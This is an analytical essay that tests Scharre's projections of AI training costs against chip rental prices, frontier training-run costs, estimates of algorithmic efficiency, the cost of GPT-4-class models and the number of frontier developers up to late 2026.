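An H100 has a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. Epoch AI treats $2 per chip-hour as the typical rent when OpenAI trained GPT-4.5. At that rate, the run would cost about $140 million, close to Scharre's figure. xAI spent an estimated $490 million to train Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about $98 million per 10^26 FLOP, almost exactly what Scharre's formula gives for July 2025.

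After that, the fit gets much worse for anyone renting chips. The table applies the same formula to published H100 rental prices and rounds the results to the nearest $5 million.

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Scharre's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $3.06 | $215 million | $125 million |
| June 2025 | $2.36 | $165 million | $100 million |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | $120 million | $90 million |
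| March 2026 | $2.35 | $165 million | $80 million |
| September 2026 | $3.28 | $230 million | $65 million |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | $190 million | $65 million |

The rents for 2024 and June 2025 come from an index by the company Silicon Data, cited in Crosley's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (2025). The October 2025 and March 2026 figures are one-year contract prices from *The Great GPU Shortage*, a report by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. The September 2026 price comes from the trading platform Ornn, as reported in 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). The last row is from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

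These sources measure slightly different things, and prices have been volatile. Ornn's figure had been $2.69 a month earlier. The median advertised price in October 2026 was $3.53, well above what customers in the transaction index were paying. The 40% is an assumption, and at 30% every cost in the third column would be a third higher. But no plausible correction would show prices falling steadily. By October 2026 the run cost about three times what Scharre's curve gives. His figures are in 2022 dollars, so inflation explains a little of the gap.

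### Newer chips

Scharre's trend depends on developers moving to better chips as they appear, and the H100 came out in 2022. NVIDIA's B200 performs roughly 2.3 times as many operations per second as the H100. In September 2026, Ornn's price for the B200 was $6.75 an hour, about twice the H100's. At those prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $210 million on B200s, only 10% less than on H100s. The B200's price was $9.52 an hour by late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

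For a short time around the end of 2025, newer chips made Scharre's projection look accurate. The investor Tunguz found that the B200 rented for only $0.28 an hour more in November 2025 than the H200, an improved H100 with the same top speed. If the H200 rented for $2 to $3 an hour, a 10^26 FLOP run on B200s would have cost between $70 million and $100 million. Scharre's curve gives about $86 million for that month.

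Developers can also get more operations out of a chip by using less precise numbers. For a MiniMax model trained with 8-bit numbers, Denain and Wu assume the chip's top speed is about 1.5 times as high. This speedup would lower the October 2026 figure from $190 million to about $125 million, still twice the projected price.

### Why chips stayed expensive

Until late 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, most of the industry expected H100 rents to keep falling as NVIDIA shipped its newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200. Instead, demand grew faster than supply. People were using AI agents and image and video generators much more, and open-weight models had given many more companies a reason to rent chips. Memory prices also jumped, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies delayed or dropped new data centers as a result, which made the shortage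 worse. By March 2026, some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the price they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

Purchase prices have not fallen either. Epoch AI's projection used a price of $30,000 per H100 at the start of 2025, including servers and networking. At Scharre's rate of improvement, the same computing power should have cost about $18,000 by July 2026. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a cloud company's price survey, found the card alone selling for $25,000 to $35,000 that month.

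Scharre's 2.1-year doubling time describes how quickly chips improved between 2010 and 2023. It doesn't account for demand, which also affects the price of renting chips. If AI companies spend enough on chips, they can make a fixed amount of compute more expensive for everyone else, even while chips improve. Something like this seems to have happened in 2026.

The shortage hurts newcomers most. To finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, a company needs about 29,000 H100s. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis had trouble finding even 64, and half the providers it asked had sold out. The leading AI companies had secured huge numbers of chips on four- or five-year contracts and were renewing their existing rentals.

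Companies that design their own chips are better protected, because they don't pay NVIDIA's profit margin. Epoch AI finds that some of these custom chips deliver more performance per dollar than NVIDIA's.

### What the largest runs cost

The price of 10^26 FLOP determines the cost of reaching a fixed threshold, but a developer at the frontier has to pay for ever larger runs. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of those costs. This research is the source of the 2.4-fold annual growth mentioned in the first section. The paper's version of the estimate uses 41 models and has a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Scharre had arrived at nearly the same rate by subtraction, but both estimates relied on Epoch AI's data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

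Cottier and colleagues counted only electricity and the value that hardware loses during the final training run. They assumed that a chip loses about 28% of its value in its first year. On average, 44% of the cost was for AI chips, 29% for the rest of the servers, 17% for the network connecting them and 9% for energy. They also calculated the cost of renting the same hardware, which was about twice as high on average and grew at about the same rate.

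Cottier and colleagues estimated by their main method that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train. If training costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They concluded that only a few large companies and governments would be able to pay for frontier models.

| Training finished or model released | Scharre's projection | Most expensive known run |
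|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $280 million | about $400 million (GPT-4.5) |
| 2025 | $650 million | $490 million (Grok 4) |
| 2026 | $1.5 billion | none known above Grok 4 by September |

The figure for GPT-4.5 combines the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips, the length of the run and the price of renting the chips. The low ends of those ranges would give $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion. The figure is twice the $200 million that Epoch AI has given elsewhere for GPT-4.5's pre-training.

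Up to mid-2025, costs were growing about as fast as Cottier and colleagues had found. Their trend gives about $220 million for February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5. Rental costs are about double that, so $400 million in rent is close to their trend. The billion-dollar run is still unconfirmed, but OpenAI could easily afford one, and the forecast may already have come true without anyone outside the company knowing. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that went to research and development (R&D), and a tenth of that half to final training runs, OpenAI would have $2.5 billion for them.

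Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected costs to rise much faster. According to Fortune (2024), he suggested in August 2023 that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that a $10 billion model might appear by 2025. The most expensive known run by the end of 2025 cost about a twentieth of the $10 billion figure. Amodei may have meant the full cost of developing a model, which would make the $1 billion figure much more plausible. But in April 2024, as Cottier and colleagues note, he predicted that companies would spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year, and there is no evidence that any did.

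### One run and the whole cost of development

Estimates of what GPT-4 cost range from $40 million to $800 million, depending on what they include.

| What the figure covers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Hardware's loss of value in the final run, plus energy (Cottier and colleagues) | $40 million |
| Final run, as used by Scharre | $50 million |
| Hardware's loss of value over the whole development (Cottier and colleagues) | $90 million |
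| Sam Altman's own figure, without details | more than $100 million |
| Buying the hardware (Cottier and colleagues) | $800 million |

The lowest figure applies only to a company that already has the chips and can keep using them after the training run. A newcomer has to buy the chips, which costs 20 times as much, or find someone to rent them from.

The cost of a 10^26 FLOP run also depends on whether the developer buys or rents its chips, and on whether the full purchase price is counted. A developer that buys 29,000 H100s at $30,000 each and trains for 100 days spends about $870 million up front. By the method of Cottier and colleagues, each chip loses about $1.10 of value per hour, so the run costs about $77 million plus electricity. A company that rents the chips at $2.74 an hour each pays $190 million and owns no chips at the end. The owner's cost may be lower than the formula implies,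 because H100s have held their value well.

Cottier and colleagues found that pay for researchers and engineers, including company shares, made up 29–49% of the total cost of developing four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. This broader estimate still leaves out the cost of acquiring training data and of the data center buildings. OpenAI credited 25 people for GPT-3 and 284 for GPT-4.

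Experiments turned out to be the biggest difference. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, counting experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning. Scharre thought the full cost of a frontier model might be about twice that of the final run. Denain and Wu later compared the cost of final runs with three companies' total spending on R&D compute. Two of them, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), published their spending when they went public in January 2026.

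| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

By this measure, the companies spent between four and ten times as much on R&D compute as on the final runs of the models they released. This ratio is broader than the one Cottier and colleagues assumed, because it includes basic research and unreleased models. Experiments also use chips less efficiently, so the gap would be smaller in FLOP than in dollars. The shares are uncertain, and MiniMax's would be about 12% without its video generator, Hailuo. Total spending is still the more relevant number for a company deciding whether to become a developer.

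A company that follows the leaders should be able to skip some experiments by learning from published work, rumors or the outputs of better models. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Zhipu's doesn't, so Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. Both companies spent far less than OpenAI, and their bills suggest that a developer behind the frontier could operate with $140 million to $220 million of R&D compute a year, plus staff costs.

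The cost of a final training run can fall while a developer's overall costs rise, so forecasts based only on final runs can mislead. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's R&D compute spending would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Scharre's curve, the billion-dollar forecast by Cottier and colleagues, and the European Commission's estimate for 10^25 FLOP all cover only the cost of the final training run. They are useful for comparing models, but they make entry look much cheaper than it is.

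### More money than anyone assumed

Scharre assumed that the largest companies could spend tens of billions of dollars a year on training if the payoff were big enough, and that anything more would probably take a government. This seemed generous at the time; Meta's entire capital spending in 2022, for instance, was $32 billion. In a version of his projection where cost growth gradually slows, companies can afford the training costs until the mid-2030s.

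Total investment has grown much faster than Scharre's limit on training spending would suggest. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI across all companies is approaching $1 trillion a year. These totals show that Scharre underestimated how much private money AI could attract, but they include the cost of serving users, so they don't show that anyone has exceeded his limit for training.

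Companies spent most of this money on experiments, serving users and chips, not on bigger final runs. Chips had become more expensive, partly because of the companies' own demand. The largest known run still cost about half a billion dollars, while Scharre projected $1.5 billion for 2026 and $3.6 billion for 2027.

Scharre's conclusion about the number of developers has held up so far. Only one to three are known to have passed 10^26 FLOP, and about five have enough chips to do so. Many companies could pay $155 million for a training run, so the price of the run can't be the main reason so few have passed that threshold. But at OpenAI's ratio, a developer that spends $155 million on final runs spends about $1.6 billion a year on R&D compute, and even at MiniMax's ratio it spends almost $700 million. Far fewer companies can afford that, and those that can still have to find the chips and people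 who know how to use them.

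## The compute needed to match GPT-4

A company that only wants to match GPT-4 can limit its spending on expensive chips by using fewer of them. Scharre's steeper curve gives the cost of reaching GPT-4's performance with the best methods available in each year. It falls from $50 million in 2022 to $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 by 2026. The costs of real training runs have stayed fairly close to it. DeepSeek-V3 cost more than twice what the curve gives for December 2024, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b cost about half what the curve gives for August 2025.

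### How the curve works

Scharre added a second trend to the 2.1-year doubling in computing speed per dollar: algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months. Together the two trends reduce the cost each year by a factor of:

2^(12/8.4) × 2^(1/2.1) = 2.69 × 1.39 ≈ 3.7

At this rate, the $50 million cost falls by a factor of 14 in two years and almost 200 in four. Most of the drop comes from efficiency gains. With better chips alone, a GPT-4-class model would still cost about $13 million in 2026.

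Small changes in the two rates make a big difference after four years. Scharre's 95% ranges for the doubling times were 5.3 to 13 months for efficiency and 1.6 to 2.9 years for hardware. The cost in 2026 would be $1.5 million if both were at the slow end and $17,000 if both were at the fast end.

In the comparisons below, the curve starts in August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, so it reaches $250,000 in August 2026.

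### Where the 8.4 months came from

Scharre took the efficiency figure from a study that was still unpublished, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard sets of text, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. For each model they knew the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word. They then fitted a formula of this kind:

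loss = A / (effective parameters)^a + B / (effective data)^b

Effective parameters and effective data are the real amounts multiplied by factors that grow at a steady rate each year. A 2020 model counts as larger than a 2015 model of the same size because its developers had better methods. Training compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the two growth rates add together. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 20 months and effective data every 14.5 months, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every 8.4 months.

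Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that did well at predicting models left out of the fit. Its 95% interval for the time it takes the compute needed to halve is about 5 to 14 months, or a 1.8- to 5.3-fold fall a year. The conference version, published later in 2024, gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or 1.5- to 64-fold a year. At 64-fold a year, matching GPT-4 would cost 80 cents in 2026, so the upper end is too high to be useful for forecasting.

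The central estimate of the halving time had also changed before publication. In November 2023, Pilz and colleagues cited a halving time of 10 to 25 months from forthcoming work on language models, apparently an earlier stage of the same project. With those figures, Scharre's method would have given a cost of $480,000 to $3.5 million for 2026.

The trend that Ho and colleagues estimated implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but they never saw a gain that large between any two models in their data. They wrote that they had no compelling evidence that an extremely small model could match a much larger one by applying every modern technique. The curve holds only if something like that happens by 2026. The study covered only pre-training, so it left out the gains from post-training.

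### What later studies found

Later estimates of the rate of efficiency progress range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that sources disagree about this rate by an order of magnitude. They disagree partly because they measure different things.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
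| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training, from benchmark scores | 6-fold |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | General range | 2- to 6-fold |
| Scher | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Mainly model design, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
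| Patel and Han | Small experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |

The two lowest figures rely on experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without various innovations. Most of the changes each saved less than half the compute, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten. The main exception was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which GPT-4 and nearly every current language model use. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one.

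Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain since 2012 at 3,360-fold when extrapolated to the scale of notable models in 2023. For small training runs, it was under 100-fold. The transformer and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of the larger gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. A company with a small budget would therefore have gained much less from the same discoveries than one with a large budget.

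Using the historical trend to project the compute needed to match GPT-4 has another problem. The transformer dates from 2017, and the better balance between model size and training data was public by early 2022, so OpenAI could use both for GPT-4. Neither could further reduce the compute needed to match it afterwards. If model design were the only source of progress, that compute should have fallen slowly after 2022.

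These experiments have a weakness too, because they were tiny. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) points out that the largest used about 10^18 FLOP, so conclusions about large models require extrapolating by five orders of magnitude. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress mostly favoured large training runs, and describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm gives no benefit until the developer has enough compute to use it. That case can't fully account for GPT-4-class models, given how little compute some of them have used.

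Better data explains part of the difference. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined training recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. They warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity for lower-quality text. In a follow-up, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach found a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stayed fixed.

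Learning from a stronger model can save even more compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the stronger model, BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute. Such figures usually leave out the compute used for the stronger model, so the saving seems to come entirely from greater efficiency.

In Epoch AI's 2026 article, Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, now guesses that efficiency improves about tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho also worked on, gives a central estimate of sixfold, but its main method assumes that the gain is the same at every scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more conservative range of 2- to 6-fold.

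Some of the estimates around threefold or fourfold a year agree by coincidence, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. It compares three well-known estimates with halving times of six to eight months, two of which concern training and the third the cost of running a model.

### Catching up with an existing model

The most relevant estimate for counting developers comes from Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher separates two questions that people often treat as one: how much algorithmic progress improves the most advanced models, and how quickly others can match an existing model with less compute. Scharre's curve describes the second.

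Scher took several score levels on the Artificial Analysis index. For each level, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them. The compute needed to reach a given level fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and by a weighted average of about 60-fold.

GPT-4 appears to be the starting point for four of the levels. At the highest of these, the compute needed fell 8.6-fold a year between March 2023 and July 2025, or about 150-fold in total. It halved every four months, twice as fast as Scharre assumed. A 150-fold drop from GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would bring the requirement down to about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

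The method is fragile. Across all levels, the results range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and the index scores for some older models were only estimates. A reader also objected that newer models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. Scher agreed that the exact numbers were unreliable. He forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold. Even so, the data are hard to reconcile with a rate as slow as twofold a year for models at GPT-4's level.

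### A slower forecast from 2022

The forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected much slower progress, although their question was about images. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record. For one question, participants forecast how much training efficiency on ImageNet classification would improve by 2024 and 2030, compared with AlexNet, a leading model of 2012.

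Hadshar and the institute converted the answers into yearly rates. The superforecasters' rates ranged from 1.2- to 1.6-fold a year (0.09 to 0.2 orders of magnitude), and the experts' from 1.4- to 1.7-fold. Combined with Scharre's hardware trend, those rates would put the cost of matching GPT-4 at $1.6 million to $5.8 million in 2026.

That is far too high, but it isn't a failed forecast about GPT-4, because the forecasters never said that language models would improve at the same rate. They also had reasons specific to ImageNet for expecting efficiency gains to slow. Some thought the 44-fold improvement over seven years was unsustainable. Others noted that nobody was submitting new results to the public leaderboard, that researchers might prefer accuracy to efficiency, and that image classifiers might soon be good enough.

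The tournament forecasters may also have been too pessimistic about images. Pilz and colleagues cite a later study which found that the compute needed for ImageNet halved every nine months up to 2022, a 2.5-fold fall each year. But that study used a different method, so its result can't be used to score the tournament question directly.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a good test of Scharre's curve because its technical report is so detailed. DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours to train it on H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. Pre-training took 2.664 million of the hours, extending the amount of text the model can handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

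The $5.6 million covers the final training of one model. DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes staff and chip purchases. It is therefore comparable to Scharre's $50 million figure for GPT-4's final run.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule gives:

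6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The chip-hours are consistent with this total, because each chip would have performed about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second during pre-training. That is 35% of an H100's usual top speed, which is normal for a large run.

V3 used about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute, 21 months after GPT-4's release. This implies that the compute needed halved about every eight months, close to the 8.4 months in Scharre's curve. The match is partly luck, because the halving time could be anywhere from six to 12 months across the 90% range that Scharre quotes for GPT-4's compute, 1.1 to 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting from the end of GPT-4's training instead of its release would add about two and a half months to the central estimate.

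V3 was also better than GPT-4, so the comparison understates the gain in efficiency. It scored 88.5% on MMLU, compared with GPT-4's 86.4%, and its lead was much larger on harder tests of mathematics and science. DeepSeek could presumably have matched GPT-4 with a smaller or shorter training run.

However, the comparison may overstate what DeepSeek achieved by its own methods. V3's training text may have included answers from other companies' models, whether or not DeepSeek collected them on purpose. DeepSeek also used outputs from one of its R1 reasoning models in post-training, and the V3 total doesn't include the compute used to develop that model. If V3 learned a lot from stronger models, a company without access to such models would have needed more than 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to get the same result.

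V3 cost 2.4 times the $2.3 million that the curve gives for December 2024, even at the GPU rental price DeepSeek assumed. The market price for H100s that autumn was higher, closer to $3 an hour.

### The cheapest GPT-4-class models

Other developers reached GPT-4's level with much less compute than DeepSeek used, at least on some tests. The costs in the table are for each final run, at $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek, Microsoft and OpenAI published their chip-hours or the numbers needed to work them out. The cost for EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, from the Korean company LG, is an estimate based on the model's size and about 12 trillion training tokens, assuming the chips ran at 40% of their top speed.

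| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost | Scharre's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $5.6 million | $2.3 million |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 8.2 × 10^23 | $1.9 million | $2.3 million |
| EXAONE 4.0 1.2B | July 2025 | 8.6 × 10^22 | $120,000 | $1.1 million |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | about 3.1 × 10^23 | $440,000 | $950,000 |

Microsoft's Phi-4, released in the same month as DeepSeek-V3, was already on the curve for the compute needed to match GPT-4. However, it was trained partly on data generated by GPT-4o, and it matches GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index but not on Arena.

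EXAONE 4.0 1.2B is by far the cheapest of the four. In Scher's data it scores at least 25 on the Artificial Analysis index, while GPT-4 seems to score between 20 and 25. By that test, the cost of a GPT-4-class model fell below $250,000 a year earlier than the curve predicted. But step-by-step reasoning raises scores on the index, and a model this small can't match GPT-4's breadth of knowledge, so few people would accept it as a replacement.

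The more convincing example is gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that it used about as much training compute as GPT-3. According to OpenAI's model card, a larger model in the same family took 2.1 million H100-hours to train and gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times fewer, which fits Epoch's estimate well. gpt-oss-20b scores 85.3% on MMLU, about a point below GPT-4, and roughly twice as high as GPT-4 on GPQA.

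It has two advantages that a simple cost comparison leaves out. It reasons at length before answering, so it uses more compute per answer than a model of its size otherwise would. OpenAI may also have trained it on the outputs of the company's much stronger models, as one of Scher's readers suggested.

None of these models is from 2026, the year of the $250,000 figure. At October 2026 rental prices, repeating the gpt-oss-20b run would cost about $600,000, and repeating EXAONE's about $165,000. Repeating the run for IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, which ranks just above GPT-4 on Arena's November 2026 board, would probably cost an amount between those two. If IBM used 15 trillion training tokens, a plausible amount for a small model, the cost would be about $520,000. Scharre's figure therefore looks right to within a factor of two or three. How close it is depends mostly on which test is used to judge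 whether a model matches GPT-4.

Scharre's curve was nearly right, partly because two errors offset each other: efficiency improved faster than he assumed, and computing per dollar improved more slowly. His trends implied that, in the three years to August 2025, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 20 and a dollar would come to buy 2.7 times as much computing. In fact, gpt-oss-20b used almost 70 times less compute than GPT-4, while a dollar bought only about 1.7 times as much computing at $2 an hour.

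### Wider access and the lead of large investors

Falling costs don't necessarily help small companies catch up with the leaders, because of the access and performance effects that Pilz and colleagues described in 2023. In their example, a new capability first reaches large investors, who push the frontier forward, then secondary actors, such as companies with moderate budgets, and finally compute-limited actors, such as academics and hobbyists. As the capability spreads, the large investors move on to something better.

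The first two stages describe GPT-4 well. OpenAI reached that level first, with an unusually large training run, and about 25 developers have since followed. The third stage fits less clearly. A well-funded university group could afford the final training run of gpt-oss-20b, but all four models in the table came from established companies, and a small group would still have to work out the training recipe.

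Pilz and colleagues simplified their example by assuming that actors could use only models they had trained themselves, but they recognized that releasing a model's parameters would let others use it without paying to train it. Most people with little compute got a GPT-4-class model by downloading one that had been released this way. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B became available to download 16 months after GPT-4's release. By Scharre's count, open equivalents had appeared 14 months after GPT-3 and seven months after GPT-3.5.

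The claim that large investors find new capabilities first has also held up, though a company's total research spending seems to be a better guide to who leads than the size of its largest training run. OpenAI and Anthropic, which lead Epoch AI's index, both spend enormous sums on compute. But xAI had the largest known training run and no model in the index's top ten, and GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

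Pilz and colleagues also expected secret methods and faster-growing budgets to widen the leaders' advantage. So far, followers have kept up better than that suggests. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, with less training compute, and Epoch AI thinks distillation may have helped. A follower can learn from the leader's answers, so each new frontier model lowers the compute needed to match it. The simple model omits this effect because it assumes that a follower's efficiency doesn't depend on what the leader has built.

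Epoch AI notes that distillation lets a developer reach an existing level of capability with less compute, but doesn't by itself take the developer beyond the strongest model available to learn from. Distillation therefore increases the number of GPT-4-class developers much more than the number that can compete for the lead.

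## Which organizations entered and which left

By November 2026, 17 developers outside China had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP or matched GPT-4, but only about eight of them were still training new models near the frontier.

To get a number of developers from a cost projection such as Scharre's, a forecaster has to assume that organizations that can afford a training run will do one, and that they will then keep training large models. The first assumption held up poorly. Microsoft, for example, had plenty of money and chips, but Epoch AI reviewed its releases in mid-2025 and found no model above 10^25 FLOP. The second assumption held up better, since seven of the nine developers outside China that had passed that threshold were still training large models in late 2026.

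### The developers outside China

The table lists the developers outside China known to have passed 10^25 FLOP, or to have matched GPT-4 on Arena or Epoch AI's index with a model they trained themselves. If a leaderboard is the only evidence, the table gives the leaderboard's date, and the developer may have qualified earlier.

| Developer | Founded | Main source of money | First known to qualify | Late 2026 |
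|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Investors, including Microsoft | March 2023 (GPT-4) | Near the frontier |
| Inflection | 2022 | Investors, over $1.5 billion | Late 2023 (Inflection-2) | Left |
| Google | 1998 | Own revenue | December 2023 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | Near the frontier |
| Mistral | 2023 | Investors, €3 billion in the latest round | February 2024 (Mistral Large) | Near the frontier |
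| Anthropic | 2021 | Investors, including Amazon and Google | March 2024 (Claude 3 Opus) | Near the frontier |
| NVIDIA | 1993 | Own revenue | 2024 (Nemotron-4 340B) | Near the frontier |
| Meta | 2004 | Own revenue | 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B) | Near the frontier |
| xAI | 2023 | Investors, then SpaceX | 2024 (Grok-2) | Near the frontier |
| Aramco | 1933 | Own revenue | 2024 (Metabrain) | No newer large model known |
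| Microsoft | 1975 | Own revenue | December 2024 (Phi-4) | Near the frontier |
| Amazon | 1994 | Own revenue | By the end of 2024 | Behind |
| Cohere | 2019 | Investors | By the end of 2024 | Behind |
| AI21 Labs | 2017 | Investors | By the end of 2024 | Behind |
| Reka AI | 2022 | Investors | By the end of 2024 | Behind |
| Ai2 | 2014 | Mostly philanthropy | By December 2025 | Behind |
| Inception | 2024 | Investors | By December 2025 | Behind |
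| IBM | 1911 | Own revenue | By November 2026 | Behind |

"Near the frontier" is a loose category for developers with a large new model, from the second half of 2026 or shortly before, that plausibly competes with at least the best open-weight models. Microsoft qualifies because of the in-house models it announced in June, which *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes as frontier models. NVIDIA qualifies because of its Nemotron 3.5 models, but Mistral claims that its own latest model is well ahead of every other open-weight model from the US or Europe. Excluding Microsoft and NVIDIA leaves six developers, and excluding Mistral as well leaves the five companies whose chip use Epoch AI tracks.

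| Standard | Ever met it | Near the frontier in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 9 | 7 |
| 10^25 FLOP or GPT-4's performance | 17 | 8 |

Few of the other nine developers left the frontier. Most matched GPT-4 in late 2024 or later, when the leading models were already better, and then stayed behind. Amazon is the hardest to classify because it has the money and chips to catch up.

The total of 17 probably omits a few developers. Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access*). Inkling is unlikely to be worse than GPT-4, but Thinking Machines isn't among the developers counted on Arena. LG would also qualify if the test were the Artificial Analysis index instead of Arena.

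### xAI and Mistral

Money was the only barrier to entry in the cost projections, so they allowed for a newcomer like xAI, the first developer known to use more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model.

xAI still had money problems. According to Asplund, in *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*, the company raised $20 billion in January 2026, when it and the social network X together had revenue of about $3.8 billion a year. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reports that xAI had billions of dollars of debt and that its revenue came largely from Musk's other businesses. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February. SpaceX had no comparable models of its own, so the merger did not change the number of developers, but it may have kept xAI from dropping out.

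SpaceX then became a supplier to Anthropic, one of xAI's main competitors. According to Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026), SpaceX had trouble connecting its Colossus 1 data center to its other sites, partly because the chips didn't match, and rented it to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic also uses SpaceX's newer site, Colossus II, where Grok 5 is being trained. The related agreements cover about 325,000 NVIDIA chips, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

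xAI is still a developer, since it released Grok 4.6 in August, but its very large supply of chips hasn't put it in the lead. Grok 5 was due in early 2026 but had not been released by 7 December. In November, Musk conceded that Grok 4.8, then in testing, was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Mistral, a French start-up, entered with much less money. Within a year of its founding, it trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. Two months earlier, experts had told Bloomberg that GPT-4 was the only model to meet that threshold.

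In the first half of 2025, Mistral added no model to Epoch AI's list, which a forecaster could easily have mistaken for an exit. But in October 2026 it released a preview of Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters that uses 49 billion of them for each token. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 NVIDIA Grace Blackwell chips in its own data centers. The run took roughly two months, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. If each chip is about as fast as a B200 and reached 40% of its top speed, the total is:

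3,800 × 2.3 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.2 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

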